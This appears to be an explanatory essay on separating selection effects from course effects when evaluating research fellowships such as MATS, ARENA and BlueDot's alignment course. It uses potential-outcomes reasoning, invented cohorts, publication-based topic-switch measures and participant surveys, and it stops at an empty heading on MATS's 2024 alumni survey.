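# Did the course cause the career change? Separating selection from training in intensive research courses

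## Why alumni in a new field do not show that the course moved them

Intensive research courses, usually summer schools, bootcamps or mentored fellowships, prepare people for work in a research field. They are mostly full-time and last from a few weeks to a few months. Many exist to bring people in from elsewhere, so organisers and funders tend to judge them by field switches, meaning lasting moves of a person's main work from one research field to another. But people who sign up for a demanding course in a new field are often already moving towards that field. An evaluator therefore has to separate the change that attending caused (the course effect) from the differences between attendees and others that would exist even if the course had never run (the selection effect).

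Several recent examples come from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. MATS, a twelve-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, wrote in its call for applications for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. According to another MATS announcement for the same round, that percentage is of alumni who graduated before 2025.

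Even if 80% of alumni do work in the field, the course could have had a large effect, a small one or none. The figure would be the same whether hardly any of them or nearly all of them would have entered the field without the course.

ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety work, reported that 26 people finished its May and June 2026 round. Six of them had confirmed full-time jobs in the field due to start within four months, and all six had their offers before the course began. Eight of the 26, possibly including some of the six, had come straight from AI safety work or fellowships. A follow-up next year would correctly count these people as alumni working in the field. Participants learned in mid-April that they had a place on the course, which might have helped somebody's job application, but the teaching cannot have produced the six offers.

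### Two outcomes for one person

Statisticians describe this problem using potential outcomes. For one person and one date, say three years after the course, Y is 1 if she works in the new field on that date and 0 if she does not. Her two potential outcomes are Y₁ if she attends the course and Y₀ if she does not, and the effect of the course on her is Y₁ − Y₀. A value of 1 is a conversion, a switch that would not have happened without the course. A value of 0 means the course made no difference to whether she works in the field, and −1 means it deterred her from a switch she would otherwise have made.

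Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. If she attends the course, Y₀, her outcome without it, is counterfactual, and longer follow-up will not reveal it. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a chapter of Scott Cunningham's textbook on causal inference, contrasts the missing outcome, which never existed, with lost car keys, which still exist somewhere. A bigger cohort does not help, because each person is still missing one of the two outcomes.

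"Without the course" also needs a definition. The sensible one is whatever she would otherwise have done, whether that was staying in her job, studying alone or joining a rival fellowship. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) states the usual assumptions that both potential outcomes are well defined for each person and that neither depends on who else receives the treatment. The second assumption is doubtful where jobs are scarce. If an attendee takes a post that a rejected applicant would otherwise have filled, the course has changed that applicant's outcome too.

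Since nobody can measure the effect on one person, evaluators aim for an average. The average of Y₁ − Y₀ over the people who attended is the course effect on attendees. Economists call it the average treatment effect on the treated, where "treatment" covers everything about attending, not only the teaching. What an evaluator can observe is how attendees fared with the course and how some other people fared without it. In words:

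observed difference = course effect on attendees + selection bias

In symbols, with D = 1 for attendees, D = 0 for the others, and E[ … | D ] for the average within a group:

E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0] = (E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=1]) + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

The equation holds because E[Y₀ | D=1], the rate at which attendees would have entered the field without the course, appears on the right once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. It is the only quantity in the equation that nobody observes. The last bracket is the selection effect, which statisticians call selection bias. It is how much the two groups' rates of entering the field would differ if neither had attended.

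That gap can account for all of the observed difference. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) supposes that smoking marijuana has no effect on lifespan, but that the people who choose to smoke it would have had worse health anyway. Smokers then die younger on average, even though the causal effect is zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives an example with real data. Children in a school meal programme had a body-mass index 0.53 higher than other children. After the analysis adjusted for differences in background, two regression estimates were 0.06 and −0.02, neither distinguishable from zero.

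Selection can also hide a benefit. Cunningham's chapter gives an invented example in which a doctor knows how long each of ten patients would live with and without a ventilator, and ventilates only the five who would live longer with one. Ventilators add 4.4 years to those five patients' lives on average. Without them, the five would have lived 2.6 years on average, compared with 7.4 for the others, because they were much sicker. That difference of −4.8 years is the selection bias, and it outweighs the 4.4-year benefit, so a simple comparison shows the ventilated patients living 0.4 years less than the rest. A course that sought out people who were struggling to enter a field could look useless for the same reason. Competitive courses choose the strongest applicants, so their selection bias very probably runs the other way and makes them look more effective than they are.

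### An invented cohort of sixty

In an invented example, 60 people attend a course, and three years later 45 of them (75%) work in the new field. Suppose we could observe what would have happened without the course, and 40 of the 60 (66.7%) would have entered the field anyway. The effect of the course is then 5 people, or 8.3 percentage points.

The organisers cannot observe that 40 of the attendees would have entered the field without the course. They may know what happened to the applicants they rejected, 15% of whom entered the field. The attendees' rate is 75 − 15 = 60 points higher. By the identity, 8.3 of those points are course effect and 51.7 are selection. Using the rejected applicants' rate as the attendees' counterfactual would therefore credit the course with 36 switches instead of 5.

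The same observations fit other counterfactuals just as well:

| Attendees who would have entered anyway | Course effect | Selection effect | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 60 (15%) | 36 people (60 points) | 0 points | 60 points |
| 40 of 60 (66.7%) | 5 people (8.3 points) | 51.7 points | 60 points |
| 45 of 60 (75%) | 0 people | 60 points | 60 points |
| 50 of 60 (83.3%) | −5 people (−8.3 points) | 68.3 points | 60 points |

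The 75% and 15% figures are equally consistent with every row. An evaluator needs other evidence, such as what attendees had planned, or a comparison group that resembles them more closely than the average rejected applicant does.

Even the 5 is a net figure. If the course converted ten people and put off five who would otherwise have entered, the totals would still be 45 and 40. *A First Course in Causal Inference* states the general result that the distributions of outcomes with and without treatment are not enough to determine the distribution of individual effects. Deterrence is plausible, since ARENA says its course may lower some participants' confidence that the field is right for them, and considers this an equally useful result. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume from here on that the invented course put nobody off, so all five are conversions.

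### Where selection enters

*The Determinants of Participation in a Social Program* (Heckman and Smith, 2003) examines participation in a large American job-training scheme of the 1980s and 1990s under the Job Training Partnership Act. It splits participation into stages: being eligible, knowing about the scheme, applying, being accepted and formally enrolling. The probability of taking part is the product of the probabilities at each stage, each conditional on passing the one before. The same trait can raise the probability at one stage and lower it at another. People with little schooling, for example, were more often eligible but less likely to know about the scheme and less likely to get through application and acceptance.

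Selection for a research course starts with who hears about it. ARENA advertises in fairly narrow channels, including established AI safety mailing lists and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, to reach people who already know something about the field. AI Safety Camp, which groups participants into project teams under a research mentor, also draws on people interested in AI safety, according to an assessment by Holton and Yagudin that the camp's organisers commissioned. Even before anyone reads the applications, then, the average applicant is more likely than most people to enter the field.

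Prior commitment, meaning how firmly a person already intends to enter the field and what steps they have taken, has much of its effect when people who have heard of the course decide whether to apply. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the roughly 2,200 applicants to the summer 2026 round of the MATS fellowship had applied before. Mentors' research groups placed 15.2% of these returning applicants on their ranked lists of candidates, against 6.2% of first-timers. MATS suggests that returners may have thought harder about AI safety by their second attempt, that weaker candidates may not reapply, or that practice improves the application. If either of the first two explanations is right, the people who end up in the cohort are unusually committed to the field.

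In the job-training scheme, recent job loss did much to determine which eligible people took part, most strongly at application and acceptance. The equivalent for researchers might be the last year of a doctorate or the month after resigning from a software job. Someone who applies at such a moment is about to move somewhere anyway, so a comparison with people settled in their jobs would attribute the effect of timing to the course.

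Course organisers may select applicants on the outcome itself. ARENA, for example, admits people partly on their likelihood of pursuing AI safety. If an admissions panel could forecast perfectly who would enter the field unaided, and admitted only those people, every alumnus would enter the field and the course's effect on entry would be zero. Real panels forecast much less well, but the better they forecast, the higher the attendees' counterfactual rate and the fewer people the course can convert. In the invented cohort, 40 of the 60 would have entered the field anyway, so even a flawless course could have converted no more than 20. A panel that wanted to maximise conversion would look for applicants likely to enter with the course and unlikely to enter without it, but these people are hard to tell from the already committed because both write enthusiastic applications.

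There can still be good reasons to admit people who are already committed to the field, since the course may improve their research. But the share of alumni who work in the field is poor evidence of that benefit.

Funders can worsen this problem by ranking courses by placement rate, which gives admissions panels a reason to choose people who would have found work easily anyway. The job-training scheme created the same incentive by rewarding local centres for the employment and wages of the people they enrolled. Heckman and Smith found evidence consistent with this practice, known as cream-skimming, particularly at formal enrolment, although some of what first looked like cream-skimming reflected who had heard of the scheme.

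Some admitted participants never arrive, and others leave early. If dropouts tend to be people who have lost interest in the field, the share of finishers working in it will be higher than the share of everyone who started. This hardly matters for ARENA, where only one of the 27 people who started dropped out. It could matter a good deal for a free online course, where people lose nothing by quitting.

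The last problem is that alumni who entered the field may be more likely to answer a follow-up survey. This is separate from the problem of who takes the course. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* distinguishes selection into treatment from what it calls sample selection, where outcomes are missing for some people. If, among the invented sixty, 36 of the 45 who entered the field replied but only 6 of the 15 who did not, the organisers would report that 36 of 42 respondents, or 86%, work in the field. The true figure is 75%. Admission by lottery would make attendees and non-attendees comparable, but it would not remove this distortion. MATS received 123 replies to an alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, and warns that the respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

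### Causes other than teaching

Even if the five conversions are real, they need not have come from anything the course taught. The training effect is only the part of the course effect that comes from what people learned. A participant may also change careers because she met a future employer, gained a line on her résumé or a reference from a known researcher, or found that she was good enough to try. Money can matter too. MATS pays a $15,000 stipend for its twelve weeks and provides housing and meals, which makes the fellowship possible for people who could not go three months without pay.

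Participants credit the courses with more than skills. When ARENA asked its 26 finishers for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 mentioned machine-learning skills and knowledge, 12 personal connections, 5 confidence and 4 better career prospects or direction (some answers fit more than one category). In the MATS survey, 32 respondents credited research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. In its commentary, MATS says that connections and résumé dominate. Skill was the most common single answer, but résumé, connections and references together drew 75 mentions. These are participants' impressions of what helped them, and someone who would have entered the field anyway can still sincerely name a benefit.

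The distinction matters when an organiser decides what to change. Putting the curriculum online for free would at best reproduce the training effect. One ARENA participant doubted that they had learned the material much faster than they would have alone, but valued the course for "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", which a website does not supply. References and credentials raise a different concern, because they can help someone get a job ahead of other applicants without making anyone a better researcher.

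### Whose effect, and by what date

The 8.3 points are an average over all sixty invented attendees, and the effect may differ among them. Suppose we rank them by the strength of their applications and find that 29 of the top 30 enter the field whether or not they attend, while 16 of the bottom 30 enter with the course and 11 would have entered without it. The totals are still 45 and 40, but the effect is zero in the top half and 16.7 points in the bottom half.

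A funder deciding whether the course should exist needs to compare the total effect, five people, with the whole cost. A funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places needs to estimate the effect on the next people down the list, which should start close to the effect on the last person admitted. That effect could be well above the average, as here, or below it if weaker applicants cannot find a research job even after the course. Comparisons with applicants who narrowly missed a place estimate the effect near the admission cutoff, and an evaluator would be mistaken to read them as the average for the whole cohort.

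A course may also accelerate a switch, bringing it about sooner than it would have happened anyway, so the count depends on when it is taken. If 40 of the invented attendees are in the field six months after the course, but 15 would have been there by then without it, the course effect at six months is 25 people. Suppose another 25 would have entered over the next two and a half years without the course. By three years, 40 would have been in the field without it, compared with 45 who are there with it, so the effect is 5. At least 20 of the original 25 were therefore accelerations. Whether a switch counts as a conversion also depends on the time horizon, since someone who would have entered in year four without the course is a conversion at year three and an acceleration at year five.

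Acceleration is plausibly a large part of what these courses do, and some organisers say it is their aim. ARENA's participants guessed that they would have needed about 9.6 weeks to learn alone what the course covered in five. In an alumni survey that MATS published in 2024, 10% of respondents said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Some scholars might have started research just as soon without the programme. When MATS scholars were asked what they might have done in the winter of 2023–24 had there been no programme, 24% named independent alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) without a mentor and 13% named such research with a mentor, though they could give several answers.

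If a course brings a researcher into the field a year early, an evaluator can count that benefit in researcher-years. The benefit is much smaller than that of adding a researcher who would otherwise never have entered the field, and a follow-up at six months can't distinguish the two. Because the measured effect depends on the follow-up date, an evaluator who chooses the date after seeing the data can, within limits, choose the size of the effect.

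## Defining a field switch and finding when it began

To count lasting changes in people's main field of work, an evaluator has to decide what to measure, how much of it qualifies as a switch, and when to measure it.

Most courses measure field switches by counting jobs. A job is easy to check and is usually the outcome the funder wants, but its title may not show what the work involves. Of two people with the title "research engineer" at the same AI company, one may be studying the risks of its models and the other working to increase their sales. Publications describe the work more directly, but they appear months or years after it began. A grant has a date, an amount and a stated purpose, but people who take salaried jobs don't need one. Stated intention is the quickest measure to collect, since courses can ask about it on the last day, but it is also the weakest, because stating an intention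 doesn't commit the participant to anything.

"Main work" suggests at least half of someone's working time. A lower threshold, such as any paid work in the field, would also count a software engineer who takes one small contract on the side. "Lasting" requires the evaluator to check on the same people twice, because some people who enter a field soon leave it. A study of doctoral admissions, *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), found that students who enrolled in a discipline new to them were less likely to graduate. A count of enrolments would probably include a fair number of moves that did not last.

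The invented cohort of sixty from the previous section shows how much these choices matter. The rows for main work at six months and at three years repeat the earlier figures, and the other rows use new invented figures.

| What counts as a switch | With the course | Without it | Course effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to enter the field, asked on the day the course ends | 57 | 54 | 3 |
| Main work in the field at six months | 40 | 15 | 25 |
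| Main work in the field at three years | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Main work in the field at both two and three years | 38 | 31 | 7 |
| At least half of papers in the field, by three years | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The same sixty people yield between 18 and 57 switches, depending on how a switch is defined. The measure that gives 57 also shows the smallest course effect, because nearly everyone who came already intended to enter the field. The organiser's most impressive figure would therefore be the least informative about the course, so the evaluator should fix the measure, the threshold and the date before seeing any results.

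### Measuring a change of topic from publications

People who study science using publication records have developed more exact measures. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, used papers from the journals of the American Physical Society, which label each paper with subject codes. The codes fall under 67 main topics, and a typical paper has about three. Each paper contributes a total weight of one, divided among its codes, so a paper with the codes 68, 89 and 89 counts as one third topic 68 and two thirds topic 89. Averaging over a scientist's first eight papers produces a list of 67 weights, the topic vector g₁, and her last eight produce g₂. The change in her interests is

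J = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Its numerator is the sum, over all topics, of the product of the two weights, and its denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. J is 0 if the scientist divides her work among topics in the same proportions at both ends of her career, and 1 if the two sets of papers have no topic in common.

Suppose a physicist's first eight papers are all on topic A, and her last eight are two on A and six on B. If we leave out the 65 topics she never writes about, g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0.25, 0.75). The similarity is 0.25 / (1 × √(0.25² + 0.75²)) ≈ 0.32, so J is about 0.68. If only four of the last eight papers were on B, J would be 0.29, and with two it would be 0.05. J therefore differs from the share of papers that moved to the new topic. An evaluator who set the threshold at J = 0.5 would require six of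 the eight papers to be on B, which is stricter than requiring at least half.

J also doesn't account for how far apart two topics are. If the codes differ completely, a move between neighbouring branches of physics scores 1, the same as a move from relativity to superconductivity. A variant called soft cosine gives partial credit for related codes.

Jia and colleagues found that most of the 14,715 physicists with at least sixteen papers had changed little, and that the number of scientists fell roughly exponentially as J rose. Complete changes were very rare, and scientists who moved mostly went to related subjects. The researchers tested this by replacing each scientist's subjects with others drawn at random from the collection. In the altered data, most scientists appeared to have changed a great deal.

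Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, identified research topics without using subject codes. They linked any two papers by the same physicist that shared at least one reference, then used an algorithm to find clusters of closely linked papers and treated each cluster as a topic. Their switching probability is the chance that two consecutive papers by a physicist belong to different major clusters. Most of the 3,420 physicists they studied, all with at least fifty papers, had only a few major topics, typically three or four.

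Suppose one scientist publishes eight papers on topics A and B in the order ABABABAB, and another in the order AAAABBBB. The first changes topic at every step, so her switching probability is 1, but J between her first four papers and her last four is 0 because each half has two papers on each topic. The second changes topic once in seven steps, a probability of 0.14, but her J is 1, and only she has made a field switch. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) points out more generally that measures of how often scientists switch cannot distinguish near moves from distant ones, and combines frequency with distance.

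Scientists often alternate between topics. Zeng and colleagues estimated that, for a typical physicist in their sample, about one paper in five shared no reference with anything she had published before. About 60% of the rest shared a reference with an older paper of hers but not with the one immediately before. They also found that switching became more frequent over the twentieth century while the number of major topics per scientist hardly changed. They attribute this pattern to people working on several topics at once. More frequent switching is therefore poor evidence that more people are changing fields permanently.

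In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) compare the journals that a new paper cites with those that its author's earlier papers cited. Their pivot measure is again one minus a cosine similarity, so it is 0 for an identical mix of journals and 1 for no overlap. An evaluator can compute it for a single new paper, without waiting for eight. On average, the further authors moved from their previous work, the less impact the new paper had. A referee's report on an earlier version, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The objection matters for a new field with few journals of its own, because if its researchers mostly cite preprints and blog posts, comparing journals may miss a researcher's move into the field or misjudge its size.

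None of these studies measures how often a course's attendees would have changed fields without it. Complete changes of topic are rare among physicists, and many alumni have made one, but this doesn't show that the course was responsible. Unlike the physicists in these samples, the alumni had applied for a course in another field.

### What publication records leave out

These studies include only people with long publication records in one discipline. Zeng and colleagues began with 236,884 authors and kept 3,420 (1.4%) for the main analysis. A physicist who wrote ten papers, left for biology and never again published in a physics journal would appear in neither that sample nor Jia's. Large changes are therefore rare in these studies partly because the samples exclude many of the people who moved furthest.

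Three years after a course, most alumni will have too few papers for a stable topic vector. With two papers before the course and two after, one invitation to help on a colleague's project can change J a lot. Jia and colleagues assume that every author of a paper is equally interested in its subject, which is doubtful for fellowships, where a participant may co-author a mentor's paper and then go back to her old field.

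Switches into young fields are also hard to find in publication records. AI safety has no settled subject code, and its researchers often publish their work on forums or release it as software. Much of the work inside companies and governments never becomes public. Some course participants were never going to write papers. The 29 participants in the seventh round of ARENA, the London course in machine learning for safety work, included seven software engineers. If one of them now builds tools for testing AI models, she has switched fields, yet a publication database may contain nothing by her.

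People who try to change discipline and fail to get in also usually leave no trace in the new field's journals. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found that applicants from other disciplines were at a disadvantage in doctoral admissions. A recommendation from someone who had published in the target discipline reduced this disadvantage by roughly three quarters, though the evidence for this reduction is only suggestive. A reference gained on a course might therefore help someone switch.

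### Dating the first step

The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, is a famous example of a course associated with career changes. Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, started it in 1945 as a short summer introduction to research on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Several physical scientists who took it later helped found molecular biology.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and Aaron Novick, a chemist from the wartime atomic project, took the course in the summer of 1947. They then ran a laboratory together at the University of Chicago, where they studied mutation in bacteria. A list of alumni outcomes would show that both switched from the physical sciences to biology.

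Szilard and Novick had both decided to move into biology before they arrived at Cold Spring Harbor. Szilard had considered the move as early as 1933 and became a professor of biophysics at Chicago in 1946. Novick recalled, in reminiscences published after Szilard's death, that Szilard had invited him to join an adventure in biology earlier in 1947 and that he had accepted almost at once. The evidence for Szilard is stronger, because his university appointment left a dated record, whereas Novick was describing his decision many years later.

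The dates rule out the course as the source of their idea to change fields, but it may still have mattered to them. Neither was trained as a biologist, and they needed somebody to teach them how to grow and count bacteria and viruses. The course could have led them to start experiments sooner or steered them towards microbes rather than some other part of biology.

An evaluator of a modern course can look for the same kind of dated evidence. A physicist might join a reading group on AI safety in January, write to a researcher in the field in March, apply for a course in April, get a place in May and resign from her job in June. She might then attend the course in September, start a new job the following March and publish her first paper in the field that autumn. Her switch came after the course if the evaluator dates it by the new job or the paper, but before the course if the evaluator dates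 it by the reading group or the letter.

The best cutoff for measuring prior commitment is usually the day she applied. She resigned in June, before any teaching, but she might not have done so without an offer of a place. Earlier steps can also be ambiguous, since people sometimes start reading about a field in order to get into a course. Still, an email or application form from the time is better evidence than her memory three years later, when she knows how her career turned out. The date also matters for event studies, which follow outcomes before and after attendance, because a job or paper that appears late can make an old decision look like a response to the course.

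An applicant's co-authors can also help date the switch. In *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2024) found that scholars with more previous collaborators were more likely to start on a new topic. Collaborators may draw people into a topic, or people may seek out collaborators because they have already chosen it. Either way, an applicant who already works with people in the new field was probably moving into it before the course.

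### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

In 2022, the team behind BlueDot Impact ran an online course in AI alignment. The course is a useful test because the team recorded what people wanted beforehand. It received 450 applications and offered 342 places. The team judged from each person's CV, experience and stated plans that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024, the team surveyed the alumni and searched their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and found that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full-time.

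The share working in the field rose from 5% to 36%. Of the 105 people added, 85 (81%) had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had at least tentative plans to do so. The other 20 (19%) had planned a different career or had no career plans. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not have been working in the field without the course, and that the course helped the other 85 find suitable work sooner and do it better.

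The 105 are 30.7% of the whole cohort and the 20 are 5.8%, so accounting for stated plans already reduces the most obvious claim by about four fifths. At £440 per student, the whole course cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20.

Whether most of the 20 really were conversions depends on how many people like them would have entered the field anyway. Let n be the number of participants who were not yet in the field and had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, and let b be the share of them who would have been working in it by January 2024 without the course. If the course put nobody off, the number of conversions in this group is

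20 − b × n

For most of the 20 to be conversions, 20 − b × n must be at least 11, so b × n can be at most 9. The totals put n between 20 and 239, the number left after subtracting the 18 and the 85 from 342. The table shows which values of b and n meet these limits.

| Participants with no stated interest (n) | Share who entered the field | Highest b at which most of the 20 are conversions |
|---|---|---|
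| 40 | 50% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 20% | 9% |
| 239 | 8.4% | 3.8% |

If n was 40, BlueDot's inference is fairly safe. If n was close to 239, the inference would fail even if only one in twenty-five participants had been heading for the field anyway. Every participant had applied to study AI alignment, so they were not a random sample of the public. The two years after January 2022 were also unusual. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the British government set up an AI Safety Institute a year later, and the number of jobs and fellowships in the field grew. Someone with no career plans at the start of that period could easily have become interested in AI safety by 2024, even without the course.

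A good argument supports BlueDot's side. Applicants to a course have a reason to exaggerate their interest in its field, so those who said they were planning another career were probably telling the truth. They are the most convincing candidates for conversion. Those who had made no plans are less convincing, since a second-year student without a career plan has not rejected anything. It would help to know how many of the 20 were in each group.

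The evaluator also should not assume that the 85 people with prior interest include no conversions, since some people who want to work in a field never get in. If a quarter of them would have given up or failed to find a job without the course, that would be about 21 conversions, more than in the other group even if all 20 of those were genuine. Prior interest makes a conversion less likely for any one person, but many more people had it. The number of people the course converted could therefore be lower or higher than 20.

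At the start, the team relied on what applicants sent in to identify AI safety work. In 2024 it looked more thoroughly, using a survey and a web search, which could make the rise look somewhat larger than it was. The organisers also had no reliable record of attendance in 2022, so the 342 may include people who accepted a place but hardly took part. If so, the figures are closer to the effect of offering places than to the effect of taking the course.

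A comparison group would help more than any refinement of these counts. The team could have searched online in the same way for the about 108 applicants who did not get a place. They would have been an imperfect comparison, but they lived through the same two years of growth. From the existing numbers, I can conclude only that some of the 20 were very probably conversions. The claim that most of them were is plausible but unproven.

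### ARENA's surveys before and after the course

ARENA measures prior commitment with a survey. Its ARENA 7.0 round ran from 5 January to 6 February 2026, and about 370 people applied for 30 places. ARENA selected applicants based on their technical ability and how likely they were to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, since the skills it teaches are useful for both. All 29 participants answered a survey before the first day and another on the last day.

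Participants rated how confident they were, out of 10, that AI safety was the right field for them. The average rose from 8.3 to 8.7, and the most common answer rose from 8 to 9. Three of the 29 participants were already AI safety researchers.

A rise of 0.4 looks small partly because scores had little room to rise. Even if every participant had finished on 10, the average would have risen by only 1.7, so the actual rise was about a quarter of the maximum. Survey researchers call this a ceiling effect. Someone who arrives at 9 can report only one more point, however much the course strengthens her resolve, and someone who arrives at 10 can only stay there or fall. The ceiling effect is a direct result of admissions, because people selected as likely to enter a field will already think it suits them.

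In the previous round, ARENA 6.0, which had 27 participants, ARENA recorded a rise from 7.7 to 8.4. Participants in the seventh round began almost exactly where those in the sixth had ended. They started 0.6 points higher than the sixth group had, and this difference was larger than the change during the seventh course.

The "before" survey also comes after applicants learn they have been admitted. ARENA told successful applicants on 24 November 2025, about six weeks before the course began. If winning one of 30 places persuaded somebody that she belonged in the field, her starting score already included that boost. Asking the same question on the application form would avoid this, but applicants would then have a strong reason to answer 10.

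An average change doesn't show how many people changed in each direction. An average rise of 0.4 across 29 people is a net gain of about 12 points. Twelve people may each have gained a point, or twenty may have gained one while eight lost one. ARENA could publish how many people's scores rose, fell and stayed the same without collecting more data.

People may use a rating scale differently as they learn. Some participants in the sixth round said they had overrated their technical skills at the start because they didn't yet know what they were missing, so the before-and-after comparison understated their progress. In the seventh round, ARENA asked people how accurately they had first rated their own knowledge, and roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated it, underestimated it and judged it correctly. That is reassuring about the average skill ratings, but confidence in a career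 could shift similarly. An 8 from someone who has only read about a field may not mean the same as an 8 from someone who has spent a month among its researchers.

Most importantly, the question measures whether participants feel suited to the field, not whether they work in it. At the end of the seventh round, four participants were in hiring processes for technical safety roles, one of them as a direct result of being at ARENA, and nearly everyone else was applying or planning to apply. These were mostly plans, reported on the last day of a course that participants rated 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment. The small rise in confidence makes it very unlikely that ARENA persuaded this group to want a career in AI safety, but the course may still have helped people who were already determined to enter the field get hired.

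### Tracing alumni through public profiles

Researchers can use public profiles to follow people after the last survey. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. The largest group, 218, came from MATS, whose own figure for alumni in the field appears in the previous section. Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety.

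Clay calls this estimate directional. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted, with no formal definition of AI safety work. Where he drew the line could affect the estimate. When a reader asked about the large AI companies, Clay estimated that around 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at them outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Whether these fellows have switched into AI safety depends on what they do there, which is often unclear from a job title.

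The dataset also contains only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who went back to banking has less reason to list three months of safety research than someone applying for jobs in the field. Suppose the profiles covered half of all alumni and 80% of the people in them worked in the field. The true share could then be anywhere from 40%, if none of the missing alumni did, to 90%, if all did. Following up with even fifty alumni who lack such profiles would narrow that range considerably.

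Profiles show the order of events better because they usually give the month a job or fellowship began, so an evaluator can see whether someone had a post in the field before a given course. Of the 647 fellows in Clay's study, 80 (12.4%) listed another fellowship before the one he was studying, and 72 (11.1%) listed one afterwards. For MATS the figures were 15.1% before and 6.9% after. If someone attended two programmes, both can count her later job as a success, so adding their alumni figures together would count her switch twice.

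The 12.4% figure probably underestimates how common earlier steps were. Clay notes that people are much less likely to list less competitive programmes, so an introductory online course may not appear. Profiles also don't usually show a reading group, a rejected application or a conversation that changed somebody's mind. Someone whose profile begins with MATS may already have spent two years trying to enter the field.

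Clay does not say how many of the fellows would have entered AI safety without a fellowship, and asks for ideas on how to find out. The same kind of job histories for applicants who did not attend could supply part of the missing comparison, but more profiles of fellows would not answer the question.

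## Asking participants what they would have done otherwise

The easiest way to estimate what would have happened without a course is to ask the people who took it. AI safety programmes depend heavily on this method. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found that every one that mentioned a counterfactual relied on participants' own reports.

Participants know things that outsiders cannot easily learn, such as which jobs they had applied for, how much money they had saved and how close they were to giving up. But they have to infer whether they would be working in the field if they had never taken the course. They can go wrong in deciding what the world without the course would look like, recalling their situation when they applied, imagining what would have happened next, or fitting their conclusion into the answers on the form.

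### How the question affects the answer

The question often doesn't make clear which programmes participants should imagine did not exist. One MATS scholar said their alternative was Astra, another fellowship in Berkeley, or doctoral research if Astra did not exist either. The first answer is needed to evaluate MATS alone, and the second to evaluate all such fellowships together. Participants also can't know everything else that would have changed. Some MATS mentors said they would have mentored for a different programme that winter, so a scholar might have found the same mentor elsewhere.

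Participants will answer "no" much more often when asked whether they would have written a particular paper without the course than when asked whether they would have pursued the same career. A participant can truthfully say that she would never have written that paper without the course, even if she would have written a different one in the same field.

Gratitude probably leads participants to give the course more credit. They have received weeks of mentoring, company and sometimes free housing, and the organisation that sends the survey may later recommend them for a job or a grant. Hindsight can bias answers in either direction. Someone who now works in the field may see the course as the turning point of her career, or she may believe she would have ended up in the field anyway.

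Answers also depend on when organisers ask. On the last day of the course, a participant can only guess what it will lead to. Three years later she knows where she ended up, but she has forgotten some of her earlier plans, and many other things have influenced her since.

MATS has some evidence on how well participants predict their own careers. It surveyed 16 scholars towards the end of a four-month extension to its winter 2023–24 programme, then followed up 18 of the 36 extension scholars about five months after it ended. Almost all of the 16 had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. One of the percentages MATS gives implies that one of the 18 worked at a technical safety organisation at the follow-up, and another implies that about three worked at established organisations. One person had founded an organisation as planned, and two had started or continued a doctorate as planned.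 But few scholars got exactly their first or second choice, and MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI) and done so.

These scholars were predicting their actual careers over a few months and had good reason to think carefully. It should be harder for participants to predict how their careers would have gone without a course. If they are just as optimistic about that, they will overestimate their chances of entering the field anyway. Self-reports can therefore understate a course's effect as well as exaggerate it.

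### False credit when conversions are rare

In the invented cohort, 45 of the 60 attendees work in the field after three years. Suppose the organisers ask those 45 whether they would be there without the course. Let C be the number of genuine conversions and A the number who would have entered anyway, so C + A = 45. Let s be the share of the converts who say they needed the course, and f the share of the others who wrongly say the same. The number of people who credit the course with their switch is then

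s × C + f × A

If s is 80% and f is 20%, four out of five people in each group answer correctly, but the totals are still misleading.

| Genuine conversions (C) | Would have entered anyway (A) | People who credit the course |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 9 |
| 5 | 40 | 12 |
| 36 | 9 | 31 |

If a course changed nobody's career, nine participants still sincerely say it changed theirs. If it changed five people's careers, twelve say so, and eight of them are wrong. If it changed 36, it gets slightly less credit than it deserves. These errors make weak courses look more effective than they are and harder to distinguish from strong ones.

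An evaluator who knew both error rates could correct for them, because

C = (number who credit the course − 45 × f) / (s − f)

With 12 people crediting the course, that gives (12 − 9) / 0.6 = 5, the right answer. But to learn s and f, she would need to know who the real converts were. If s and f are equal, the correction is impossible because converts and non-converts credit the course equally often, so their answers contain no information about its effect.

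### MATS's 2024 alumni survey

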